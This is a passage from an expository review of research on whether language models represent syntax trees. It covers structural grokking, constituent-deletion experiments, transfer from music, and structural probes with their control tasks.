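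Later studies of transformers at first gave the same negative result. Murty and colleagues (2023) then kept training their transformers long after they had reached perfect accuracy on the training examples, and the transformers began to form the held-out questions correctly. The researchers called this "structural grokking", because "grokking" was already the term for when some networks generalise long after fitting their training data. If they had stopped training earlier, they would have reported the opposite result for the same networks.

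Ahuja and colleagues point out that Murty and colleagues changed the training objective as well as the training length. The earlier experiments had trained networks only to produce the question from the statement, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs as language models, to predict every word of both. In one example with 21 tokens, a language model learns from its errors on all 21, but a network trained only to produce the question learns from the last ten. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling consistently led to strong hierarchical generalisation. A network that must also predict the statements, including those with a clause inside the subject, is trained more directly on how they are built.

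Ahuja and colleagues also removed attention heads from a trained network to look for parts that follow each rule. They found one subnetwork that generalised hierarchically and another that generalised linearly. Both persisted during training, even when the whole network's output was close to one rule. After they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they no longer found both. A network can therefore give hierarchical answers while still containing a subnetwork that follows the linear rule, and researchers could not tell this from its test-set answers.

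To explain the preference, they compared two kinds of grammar for a simpler agreement task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar G given data D is proportional to how well G predicts D and how simple G is:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

Transformers generalised hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the higher probability, but not in a case where the linear grammar did. This supports the idea that networks learn the simpler explanation of their data. It also means that the same kind of network can learn a different rule from a different set of examples.

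Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested this by changing only the copying examples. Some networks got copying examples in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Others got only examples with the extra clause at the end, or no copying examples. Each condition had 50 networks, and every network scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. The networks trained without interrupted sentences all failed to learn the hierarchical rule, while those whose copying examples were all interrupted sentences strongly favoured it.

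The copying examples never show which auxiliary to move, so the networks had to apply something they learned from copying to forming questions. This is the best evidence in these experiments for a rich reading, because copying would not help a network learn a rule that applied only to questions. It is also evidence that a transformer has no fixed preference for trees.

### Different rules from different random seeds

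A random seed sets a network's starting connection strengths and the order of its training examples. Qin and colleagues found that in mixed data this can decide which rule the network learns. They measured how much each network's held-out accuracy changed between checkpoints taken every 2,000 training steps:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the set of checkpoints. Networks with a low TV had always settled at 100% or 0%, so each had adopted one rule throughout. When 10% of the copying sentences favoured the linear rule, some stable networks ended at 100% and others at 0%, even though their data and settings were identical. The unstable networks swung between high and low scores while their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect.

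When the data contained very few distinct syntax trees, networks tended to memorise individual patterns and learned neither rule. A middling held-out score can therefore come from a network still moving between rules or from one that has no general rule. Averaging over seeds can hide this difference, since a mean of 50% might not match any single network's score.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits outside grammar. 80 times, they took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued its training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of the resulting models scored near 0% on such questions because they failed to answer in the right format, while another scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. A model three times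 as large scored around or above that level every time. Larger size may therefore reduce the variation in a given skill. However, developers rarely train the same large language model from many seeds, so a behavioural result usually describes one trained model and may not apply to the architecture in general.

DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the architecture by adding a stack, a memory that the network can read only from the top, like a pile of plates. Parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. In the most successful version, the stack holds a weighted mixture of many possible parses, and the network learns to use it from training data that contains sentences but no trees.

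They then measured the probability that a network would produce the whole question correctly. Transformers with this stack averaged 32%, whereas earlier experiments typically report 0%. A plain transformer favoured the hierarchical rule on the usual first-word score, but the linear rule when they scored the full question.

This is good evidence that a stack makes hierarchical generalisation easier to learn. It does not show that the network stores phrases in the stack, because training left it free to store anything useful there. Every transformer tested, with or without a stack, favoured the linear rule on a second task, which turned past-tense sentences into the present and required each verb to agree with its subject. Passing the question test therefore does not show that a network generally prefers trees. It might still make the verb agree with "cat" instead of "dogs" and produce "The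 dogs near the cat barks".

### Deleting words from a sentence

These small networks learn from a tiny artificial version of English, which had a vocabulary of 72 words in Qin and colleagues' study. When models are trained on real text, nobody can keep all the sentences that would settle the question out of the training data. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models*, therefore designed a task that neither people nor models were likely to have seen before. They tell each person or model that a man called John, on hearing "She had an idea", would say "she had". They then ask what he would say on hearing "We put some orders together".

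The instructions don't mention deletion or grammar. Given "We put some orders together", the answer "We put together" removes the phrase "some orders", while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not a phrase. The single example fits many rules, so the answer shows which one the person or model defaults to.

In the first experiment of the 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' study, 30 native Chinese speakers and 30 native English speakers each did 24 tests, and ChatGPT did 7,200 in each language. People and ChatGPT both deleted whole constituents more often than they would have by choosing words at random. Liu and colleagues also wrote simpler sentences with the same structure and word order in both languages. With these, people deleted a constituent in 93% of the English tests and 97% of the Chinese ones, while ChatGPT did so in 87% of the English tests and 43% of the Chinese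 ones. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version in September 2025, with 372 participants, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*.

More surprisingly, when a verb phrase ended with something like "for the future", both people and ChatGPT tended to delete that whole ending in English but only "the future" in Chinese. Even native speakers of Chinese followed the English pattern when they did the test in English. Because people and ChatGPT changed their choices between languages in the same way, both seem to have learned something specific about how each language works.

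For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a recurrent network on this task alone. It had information about each word and its position, but needed about 50 examples to match people and ChatGPT. They concluded that this information could not explain how people and ChatGPT performed. The comparison is weakened by the fact that ChatGPT had already learned from a vast amount of text and the recurrent network had not. The network's need for more examples shows that the task is hard to learn from scratch, but it is little evidence of what a well-trained model without trees could do.

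One of the journal's referees raised this problem and asked for stronger rival explanations. In replies published in the *Peer Review File*, the researchers tested how well individual properties distinguished real deletions from random strings of words. The best property was whether the string formed a constituent, except in ChatGPT's Chinese answers, where two measures based on dependency trees did about as well. The string's length and position in the sentence were less useful. The researchers also changed "constituency" to "tree-structured" in their title and explained that they meant to contrast trees in general with linear order. That narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the experiment does not decide between a constituency tree and a dependency tree.

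*Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* also tests whether ChatGPT had simply learned about constituents from grammar books or annotated sentences. ChatGPT still tended to delete constituents from meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", although it often refused to answer. When asked to draw the trees directly, it produced trees that bore little resemblance to those inferred from its deletions. The supplement reports no significant change over the 24 tests in how often people deleted constituents, so they did not seem to be learning the task as they went along.

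But deleting a constituent does not require a stored tree. In "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", the rule "delete everything after the verb" removes "on the retrieval", a complete phrase. The rule also fits John's treatment of "She had an idea". It fails for "We put some orders together", where it would remove "some orders together". A slightly better rule would be to delete from a word like "some" or "the" up to the next noun, which finds many short phrases without arranging them in a tree. That rule would fail on longer phrases that contain clauses, so the varied newspaper sentences in the study are better evidence than the simple ones.

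Individual words also influenced the choice. The *Peer Review File* reports that people were more likely to delete only the noun phrase when the verb and preposition often go together, as in "look at". The researchers suggest that people may treat such a pair as a unit, whereas classic theories of syntax group the preposition with the noun phrase that follows it. A tree built that way would not predict this effect on its own.

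Liu and colleagues also built whole trees from the deletions. They gave the same sentence with many different examples, counted how often each string of words was deleted, and searched for the tree that best fitted the counts. This search always returns a tree, so the evidence is how closely that tree matches the linguist's. One referee judged the accuracy reasonable. But each trial reveals at most one phrase, and the hierarchy comes from the researcher's program, which combines many trials. ChatGPT might compute the boundaries of a single phrase when a task requires them and never represent the whole tree at once.

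The researchers use "active use" to mean that a representation directly influences behaviour and can be inferred from it. The study gives good reason to think that information about phrases influences ChatGPT's answers. This partly meets Harding's requirement that the network use the information, but it does not show which internal states carry the information or whether they carry more than phrase boundaries.

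### From music and brackets to Spanish

Another behavioural method tests what a network trained on one kind of sequence can reuse for another. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained recurrent networks on a first corpus and froze their recurrent connections. They then trained the networks on Spanish, changing only the layer that turns words into numbers. Anything the frozen connections contribute to predicting Spanish must therefore come from the first corpus.

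They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. One corpus was piano music and another was computer code. They also made two corpora of paired numbers, in which a number's second appearance closes the pair, like a bracket. (Researchers use similar bracket languages to check interpretability methods.) In the nested corpus, the most recently opened pair must close first, as in 7 4 4 9 9 7. In the flat corpus, pairs close independently and can cross, as in 7 4 9 7 4 9.

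| First corpus | Length in tokens | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 100 million | 493 |
| Piano music | 23 million | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 100 million | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 100 million | 170 |
| Java code | 9.5 million | 139 |
| Spanish | 100 million | 52 |

Training first on music nearly halved the network's perplexity on Spanish compared with training first on random words, even though the 310 musical symbols have nothing in common with Spanish vocabulary. Flat pairs helped just as much as nested pairs, so nesting added no measurable benefit, and the ability to look back for a matching element explains both results. If Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had tested only music, code and nested pairs, their results would have suggested that networks transfer hierarchy.

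Papadimitriou and Jurafsky note, however, that the networks trained on nested pairs may well encode hierarchy, and other experiments have shown that recurrent networks can learn nested languages. The flat corpus also had an advantage that the nested one lacked, because the distances between its paired numbers were taken from the lengths of dependencies in real Spanish sentences. The equal scores could therefore come from two different benefits that happen to balance. Even so, they show that successful transfer is not enough to infer that a network represents hierarchy.

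Nomura (2026) makes this inference for transformers in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*. He trained very small models, with 33,000 to 400,000 parameters, on piano performances, then trained them on English prose, keeping all the learned weights except those in the layers tied to the vocabulary. After three passes through the prose, the smallest models had a perplexity of 373, compared with 423 for models that began from random values. Training on poetry between the music and the prose lowered this to 349. With the largest models, this longer sequence kept a 5.5% advantage even after both groups had almost stopped improving.

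These results support the claim that music helps. Nomura adds that the transferred attention weights carry "long-range dependency tracking, hierarchical pattern recognition". He also describes the 2020 experiments as an argument that hierarchy is what transfers, although the results from their flat corpus suggested otherwise. His own experiments do not compare nested and flat sequences, so they cannot separate the two abilities he names.

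His evidence about the music model itself concerns repetition and attention to distant tokens. Given a three-note motif three times, the model predicted that the pattern would continue. It also gave 89.5% of its attention to positions more than eight tokens back, which he takes as a sign that it specialises in long-range dependencies. But a model that spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions in a 256-token passage would, on average, give about 85% to positions that far back.

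The most informative comparison in the paper is with artificial music. Nomura's program writes a short motif and then repeats it, moves it up or down, varies some notes or adds a new phrase. It does not plan harmonic progressions or long arcs of tension and release. Models trained on its output reached a perplexity of 372 on English, statistically indistinguishable from the 373 for real music, although they needed three times as much data. The artificial music therefore helped with English despite lacking most of the structure that music theorists put in their trees. Motifs grouped into phrases still form a simple hierarchy, so the result does not rule out transfer of hierarchical structure. Researchers could test for this by keeping the repetitions and the distances between them but letting the repeated passages cross, as the pairs do in the flat corpus.

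## How is a tree read out of hidden states?

Around 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word in simple artificial sentences, then sorted their hidden states by similarity. The states for nouns and verbs formed separate groups, although nobody had labelled the words in training. He later plotted how the states changed during sentences with relative clauses. Their paths varied with whether the subject was singular or plural and how deeply the clause was embedded.

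Researchers have to judge by eye what a difference in a plot means. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) instead trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict specific quantities from hidden states. Their recurrent networks learned to calculate nested sums such as 5 − (2 + 3). A network could do this by finishing the bracket before subtracting it, or by keeping a running total and reversing the signs inside the bracket. After reading the 2, a network that finishes brackets first should carry the value 2, while one that keeps a running total should carry 5 − 2 = 3. The hidden states fitted the running total better, so the networks seemed to handle nested input without calculating each bracket separately.

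A diagnostic classifier predicts one quantity at each position, but a tree consists of relations among all the words. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced a probe for the whole tree, and most later work on the question builds on it.

### From hidden states to distances

The structural probe relies on the fact that distances determine a tree. Counting the edges between every two words in the dependency tree of "The dogs near the cat bark" gives their tree distances:

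| | The | dogs | near | the | cat | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| near | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bark | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Joining every pair of words at distance 1 in this table produces the tree. If a network's hidden states for the six words were the same distances apart, they would encode the whole tree.

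Raw hidden states are unlikely to match the table, because they also carry word meaning, position and much else. The probe therefore looks for a part of the states in which the distances do match. It uses a linear map B, a grid of k × m numbers that turns a hidden state of m numbers into a shorter list of k numbers. For the hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ of two words, the squared distance after mapping is

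d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, uses B to map the difference to k numbers, and adds up their squares. For the smaller version of BERT, where m is 768, and the common choice of k = 64, B contains 49,152 adjustable numbers.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better in practice, but there is also a geometric reason to use it. "Dogs" is one edge from each of "The", "cat" and "bark", and those three words are two edges from each other. With ordinary distances, "dogs" would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of the three, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances work if the steps from "dogs" to the three words each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two of the three words is then 1 + 1 = 2. Adding two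 more perpendicular steps from "cat", to "near" and "the", reproduces the whole table. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 perpendicular directions.

Training compares the mapped distances with the tree distances d_T in a corpus of sentences that linguists have already analysed. It searches for the B that minimises

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

where s is a sentence and |s| its number of words. A sentence has |s|² pairs, if we count each pair in both orders and each word with itself, so dividing by this number stops long sentences from dominating. Suppose the mapped states reproduced only word order, so that the squared distance between two words was the number of positions between them. For "dogs" and "bark" the error would be 4 − 1 = 3. Over the 15 pairs in the sentence the errors add up to 16, and counting each pair twice and dividing by 36 gives a loss of 0.89. A perfect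 match would give 0.

This training changes only B, and the network never receives a tree. The same B must also work for every sentence, including test sentences not used in training. This makes the claim much stricter than "the tree can somehow be computed from the states". Hewitt and Manning accepted that a deep neural network used as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but they wanted to test whether one linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words match their distances in the tree. If it does, the states have the kind of structural correspondence with the tree that Williams describes, though he also requires the network to exploit it.

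### From distances to a score

The mapped distances are never exactly 1, 2 or 3, so a program has to turn them into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can do this by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. For six words, the process stops after five links.

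UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of the correct edges that this tree contains. "Undirected" means that the score ignores which word depends on which, and "unlabelled" that it ignores the type of relation. The example has five correct edges:

| Correct edge | Neighbours in the sentence? |
|---|---|
| The – dogs | yes |
| dogs – cat | no |
| near – cat | no |
| the – cat | yes |
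| dogs – bark | no |

A program that uses no grammar and links each word to the next gets two of the five links right, a UUAS of 40%. A random tree uses five of the 15 possible links, so it includes each correct link one time in three and scores 33% on average. This average is fairly high because the sentence is short, and it falls to 10% for a sentence of twenty words.

The neighbour-linking score depends on the annotation scheme. Hewitt and Manning used Stanford Dependencies, which places "near" between "dogs" and "cat" in the tree, so "dogs" and "near" share an edge and neighbour-linking scores 60% on the same sentence. On their test set of newspaper text it scored 48.9%, so hidden states that carried only word position could score almost 50%. Their best result for BERT in 2019 was 82.5%, so its hidden states clearly carried more than word order.

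UUAS also weights every edge equally. Suppose a probe puts "bark" slightly closer to "cat" than to "dogs" and gets everything else right. The program links "cat" to "bark" and then leaves out the link from "dogs" to "bark", because it would close a loop. The probe still scores 80%, close to BERT's average, despite missing the edge that determines the verb form.

Distances between words don't show which word in a connected pair is the head. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate depth probe, in which the squared length of a mapped state should match the word's distance from the top of the tree. In "The dogs near the cat bark", this depth is 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs", 2 for "The" and "cat", and 3 for "near" and "the". The shallower word in each edge is the head. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the distance and depth probes to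 produce a directed tree.

### Probes with more built in

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) presents an orthogonal probe, which splits the linear map into two steps. It first rotates the hidden state with a matrix V, which leaves all distances unchanged, and then multiplies each resulting number by its own scaling factor. A penalty during training keeps V close to a pure rotation. When k equals m, the probe can produce the same distances as an ordinary B, and no others. Its advantage is that each scaling factor shows how much one direction contributes to the tree, with a factor near zero indicating almost no contribution.

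The head-word probe picks each word's head from the other words in the sentence or ROOT, the option for the word at the top. It does not require all distances to match. In the example, the right answers are "dogs" for "The", "bark" for "dogs", "cat" for "near" and for "the", "dogs" for "cat", and ROOT for "bark". Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained a probe of this kind and scored the share of heads it identified. Unlike UUAS, this score takes account of direction. But the probe chooses each head separately, so it can make "dogs" the head of "cat" and "cat" the head of "dogs". A high score therefore means that the states carry many correct head–dependent pairs, but not necessarily that they are laid out like a tree.

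The polar probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the type of relation. It keeps the structural probe's distances but also uses the direction of the step between two mapped words. Steps for the same relation should point the same way, and steps for different relations should be at right angles. In the example, the step from "dogs" to "The" should be parallel to the step from "cat" to "the", since both link a noun to its article, and perpendicular to the step from "bark" to "dogs", which links a verb to its subject. For each pair of edges, with steps v and v′, training adds the penalty

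(cos(v, v′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the edges have the same type and 0 if they do not. The cosine is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for perpendicular ones. Reversing a step changes the sign of its cosine, so the direction also shows which word is the head.

The polar probe cannot meet both of its aims exactly, even in this sentence. If the step from noun to article were the same for both nouns, "The" would be as far from "the" as "dogs" is from "cat", a squared distance of 1, but the two articles are three edges apart in the tree. The trained probe can therefore only approximate the two aims together, and a single tree drawn from its output can hide the error.

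### How well the probes do on newer models

Probing needs access to the hidden states, so these studies use models whose developers have published the parameters. The method has changed little since 2019. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still trains one linear map with 64 dimensions for each layer. Agarwal and colleagues tested 32 models with up to eight billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In most of them, the best layer was in the first half of the network. In one version of T5, most layers scored low but the best scored above 70%, so a researcher who probed only one or two layers could easily have concluded that the tree was absent.

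Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained probes at many points inside five models. For GPT-2's smallest version, the highest UUAS was 77.6%. The best point varied between models:

| Model | Number of layers | Where UUAS was highest |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | within the 8th |
| GPT-2-base | 12 | within the 8th |
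| ModernBERT-base | 22 | within the 15th |
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | after the 8th |

Vigneaux and colleagues also split UUAS by relation. The probes recover some of the corpus's 42 relations almost perfectly and others badly. Passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was seen", are among the best recovered. Adverbial clauses are among the worst. In "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", for example, the probe should link "burned" to "forgot". The two relations are about equally common in the corpus, so frequency does not explain the gap. The distance between the linked words explains a good part of it. A passive auxiliary is usually right next to its verb, while in one in ten adverbial clauses, the verb is at least 17 words from the main verb.

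The other factor was how varied the heads of a relation are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have the word x as head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. Four equally frequent heads give 2 bits if they are completely dissimilar, but almost 0 if they are near-synonyms. With distance held fixed, the score was about eight percentage points lower for each extra bit. The variety of the heads and the average and spread of the distances together accounted for 74% of the variation in score between relations.

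Vigneaux and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent syntax less abstractly than linguists do, since linguists treat the subject relation as the same for every verb. That is reasonable, but the probe could also produce this pattern. It uses a single linear map for every verb in the language, and that map may fit a varied set poorly even if the network itself handles all the verbs alike.

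The running example is a hard case. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, then tested them on artificial sentences, many of the form "The mouse by the cat moves". The polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. In the dogs sentence, this would link "bark" to both "dogs" and "cat". Because a tree can't contain a loop, it would then have to omit the correct edge between "dogs" and "cat". Wrong trees outnumbered right ones even in sentences with only one prepositional phrase.

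The polar probe did worse when the two nouns matched in number, so "The dogs near the cats bark" should be harder for it than "The dogs near the cat bark". This suggests that the mapped states partly reflect which nouns could agree with the verb. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT, which processes text in both directions. Llama and Mistral process text from left to right, so their hidden states at "dogs" cannot depend on "bark".

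The networks may still track the subject despite these failures. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most edges in the training corpus join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The network might also encode the tree in a curved form that no linear map can recover, or it might represent the sentence wrongly. The probes did find far more correct edges than a baseline that used only word positions. Their scores are good evidence that the states contain some syntactic information, but weak evidence about any particular edge between distant words.

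### In what order the parts of the tree appear

Training a separate probe on each layer shows where the whole tree is easiest to recover. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) asked instead which parts of the tree appear first. They separated the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, which form the upper part of the tree, from the links inside phrases such as the subject. In the dogs sentence, the link between "dogs" and "bark" is in the upper part, and the other four links are inside the subject phrase.

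For each layer, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of that layer and all the layers below it. They then measured S(ℓ), the UUAS for one part of the tree at layer ℓ, and calculated the average layer at which the score improved, weighting each layer by the size of its improvement:

E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / (S(L) − S(0))

L is the last layer. If the score for subject phrases started at 40%, rose to 70% at layer 2 and to 80% at layer 4, and then stayed level, E would be (2 × 30 + 4 × 10) / 40 = 2.5.

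In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases appeared in lower layers than the links to the main verb. Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT builds the tree from the bottom up, as some parsing programs do. In GPT-2, both kinds of link appeared at about the same depth.

A simpler explanation, based only on link length, also fits the BERT result. Links inside a phrase tend to be short, and links to the main verb tend to be long. Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers are better at recovering long links in general, so the order might depend on the distance between words and not on phrases. Comparing links inside phrases with links to the main verb of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

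To look for a connection with behaviour, Someya and colleagues also gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". The smaller BERT preferred the correct version in 984 of 1,000 cases and the larger one in 983. When the smaller model failed, the links to the main verb tended to appear unusually early, and when the larger one failed, unusually late. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best time to assemble the upper part of the tree. This is better treated as a hypothesis, because it rests on 16 failures in the smaller model and 17 in the larger, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

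### What the published studies report as a whole

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed research on syntax in transformer language models. They searched for studies up to the end of July 2025, kept 337 articles and recorded 3,074 individual results. These results come from behavioural studies and experiments on internal mechanisms as well as probing.

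Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. This figure counts studies by what their own researchers concluded, and does not measure how much of a tree the probes recovered or how many models contain one. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results, but they still think the literature shows that these models encode a substantial amount of syntax. With so many studies, publication bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A weakness shared by all the studies would be more serious, because more studies of the same kind would not remove it.

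The evidence is also narrow. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Most work concerns parts of speech, agreement, word order and phrase or dependency structure, which existing tools make easy to measure. Much less work covers topics where syntax interacts with meaning, such as which noun a pronoun refers to or how negation affects the rest of a sentence.

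Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that reported where in the network probes worked best, most often in the middle layers. The studies usually report that syntactic information is stronger in those layers, not that it is missing from the others. Researchers also draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so the studies agree less closely than they appear to.

Probing studies report success about equally often for every kind of syntax, but the models themselves perform better on some kinds than on others. On the English sentence pairs in BLiMP, median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement and below 75% for several topics that involve meaning, including what pronouns refer to. If a successful probe meant that a model had mastered a structure, probes should fail more often where the models do. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence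 that a probe's success does not reliably measure how good a representation is or whether the model uses it.

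## When does a successful probe tell us about the network?

A probe can recover syntax trees from a network's hidden states even if the network doesn't use trees. There are three possible explanations, and each needs a different check. The probe may have learned the task from its own training examples. It may rely on surface features, such as the distance between words, that often agree with the tree. Or the hidden states may encode the tree's edges without the network using them to make predictions.

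### A probe that memorises the answers

Researchers train a probe on correct answers. A probe for parts of speech, for example, learns from thousands of sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. If "dogs" is always a noun in these sentences, the probe can learn to recognise the word and label it a noun. It will then label "dogs" correctly in new sentences, whether or not the network distinguishes nouns from verbs.

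*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. If the labels are drawn from 45 part-of-speech tags, "dogs" might be labelled an adverb and "bark" a preposition. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and remember its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

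They tested the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with two kinds of probe. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units. On parts of speech, the two were almost equally accurate, but their selectivity was very different:

- Linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- Neural probe: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The neural probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

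For dependency trees, the control task randomly assigns each word to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. If "near" is assigned to the last word, its head in "The dogs near the cat bark" is "bark". The neural probe found 92.3% of the real heads and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single grid of numbers, found 89.0% and 82.4%, a selectivity of 6.6. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the real task would have preferred the neural probe.

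Shrinking the neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy at labeling parts of speech but raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise in the first layer, which would raise a probe's accuracy on both the real labels and the random ones.

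A control task that assigns random labels by word tests only for memorising words. A probe that guessed parts of speech from word position could still be highly selective, because position does not help predict the random labels. Some later works claim more than selectivity can support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says high selectivity indicates that the states genuinely encode the property, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) treats selectivity as isolating the linguistic knowledge in the model.

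Researchers can also design control tasks for other surface features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of how models reason in steps, assigns a random label to each position in the chain of reasoning. A probe can solve this task only by identifying a state's position in the chain. The same method could test whether a syntax probe relies on position.

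*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection by questioning whether success on random labels depends only on the probe. The paper obtains labels by prompting the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real parts of speech. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, since states that make words easy to recognise also make it easy to attach arbitrary labels to them. When selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the states have the real property, but they may still have it.

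### How much the probe has to learn

A probe's accuracy is measured after training, so it doesn't show how hard it was to train the probe to that level. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes this difficulty in the score. It uses a hypothetical sender and receiver who both have a network's hidden states, but only the sender has the correct labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels, and a lower number is better.

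One way to calculate this is to send the labels in batches. After each batch, the receiver trains a probe on all the labels so far, and the sender uses that probe's predictions to compress the next batch. If there are K possible labels and the first batch contains t₁ of them, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers the later labels, and p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label yᵢ after seeing the hidden state hᵢ. With 45 labels, each one in the first batch costs about 5.5 bits. A later label costs 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and only 0.15 bits at 90%.

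If parts of speech are easy to read from the states, the probe predicts well after a few batches and the total stays low. The total is higher for random labels because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has seen that word. This difference remains even if the probe eventually reaches the same accuracy on both tasks. Voita and Titov could therefore use a neural probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, without first adjusting its size.

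*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that description length still depends on the choice of probe and data. A probe can also learn a surface feature quickly, so a short description does not show that the states represent a tree.

Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same design but random connection strengths. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information even from these networks. This is possible because a random network still produces different states for different words and mixes in information from surrounding words, and a probe can learn to use those differences. If a probe finds 80% of tree edges in a trained network and 70% in an untrained one, only the ten-point gap is evidence of what the network learned.

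Hewitt and Liang mention a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman in which reducing the probe's training data helped distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. A probe trained on few examples can't memorise many words, so it depends more on how the network has organised them.

### Can hidden states contain more than the sentence?

These checks assume that a probe should be too simple to learn the task by itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should instead always use the most accurate probe they can find.

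They define the aim of probing as measuring I(T; h), the information that a hidden state h carries about a linguistic property T, such as a word's part of speech. Harding's first condition uses the same measure. A probe can give only a lower limit on this information, and with enough test data, a better probe only brings the estimate closer to the true value, so on this definition there is no reason to restrict the probe.

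But the same definition leads to an awkward result. A network like BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence by a fixed procedure, and no such procedure can add information about the sentence's syntax:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

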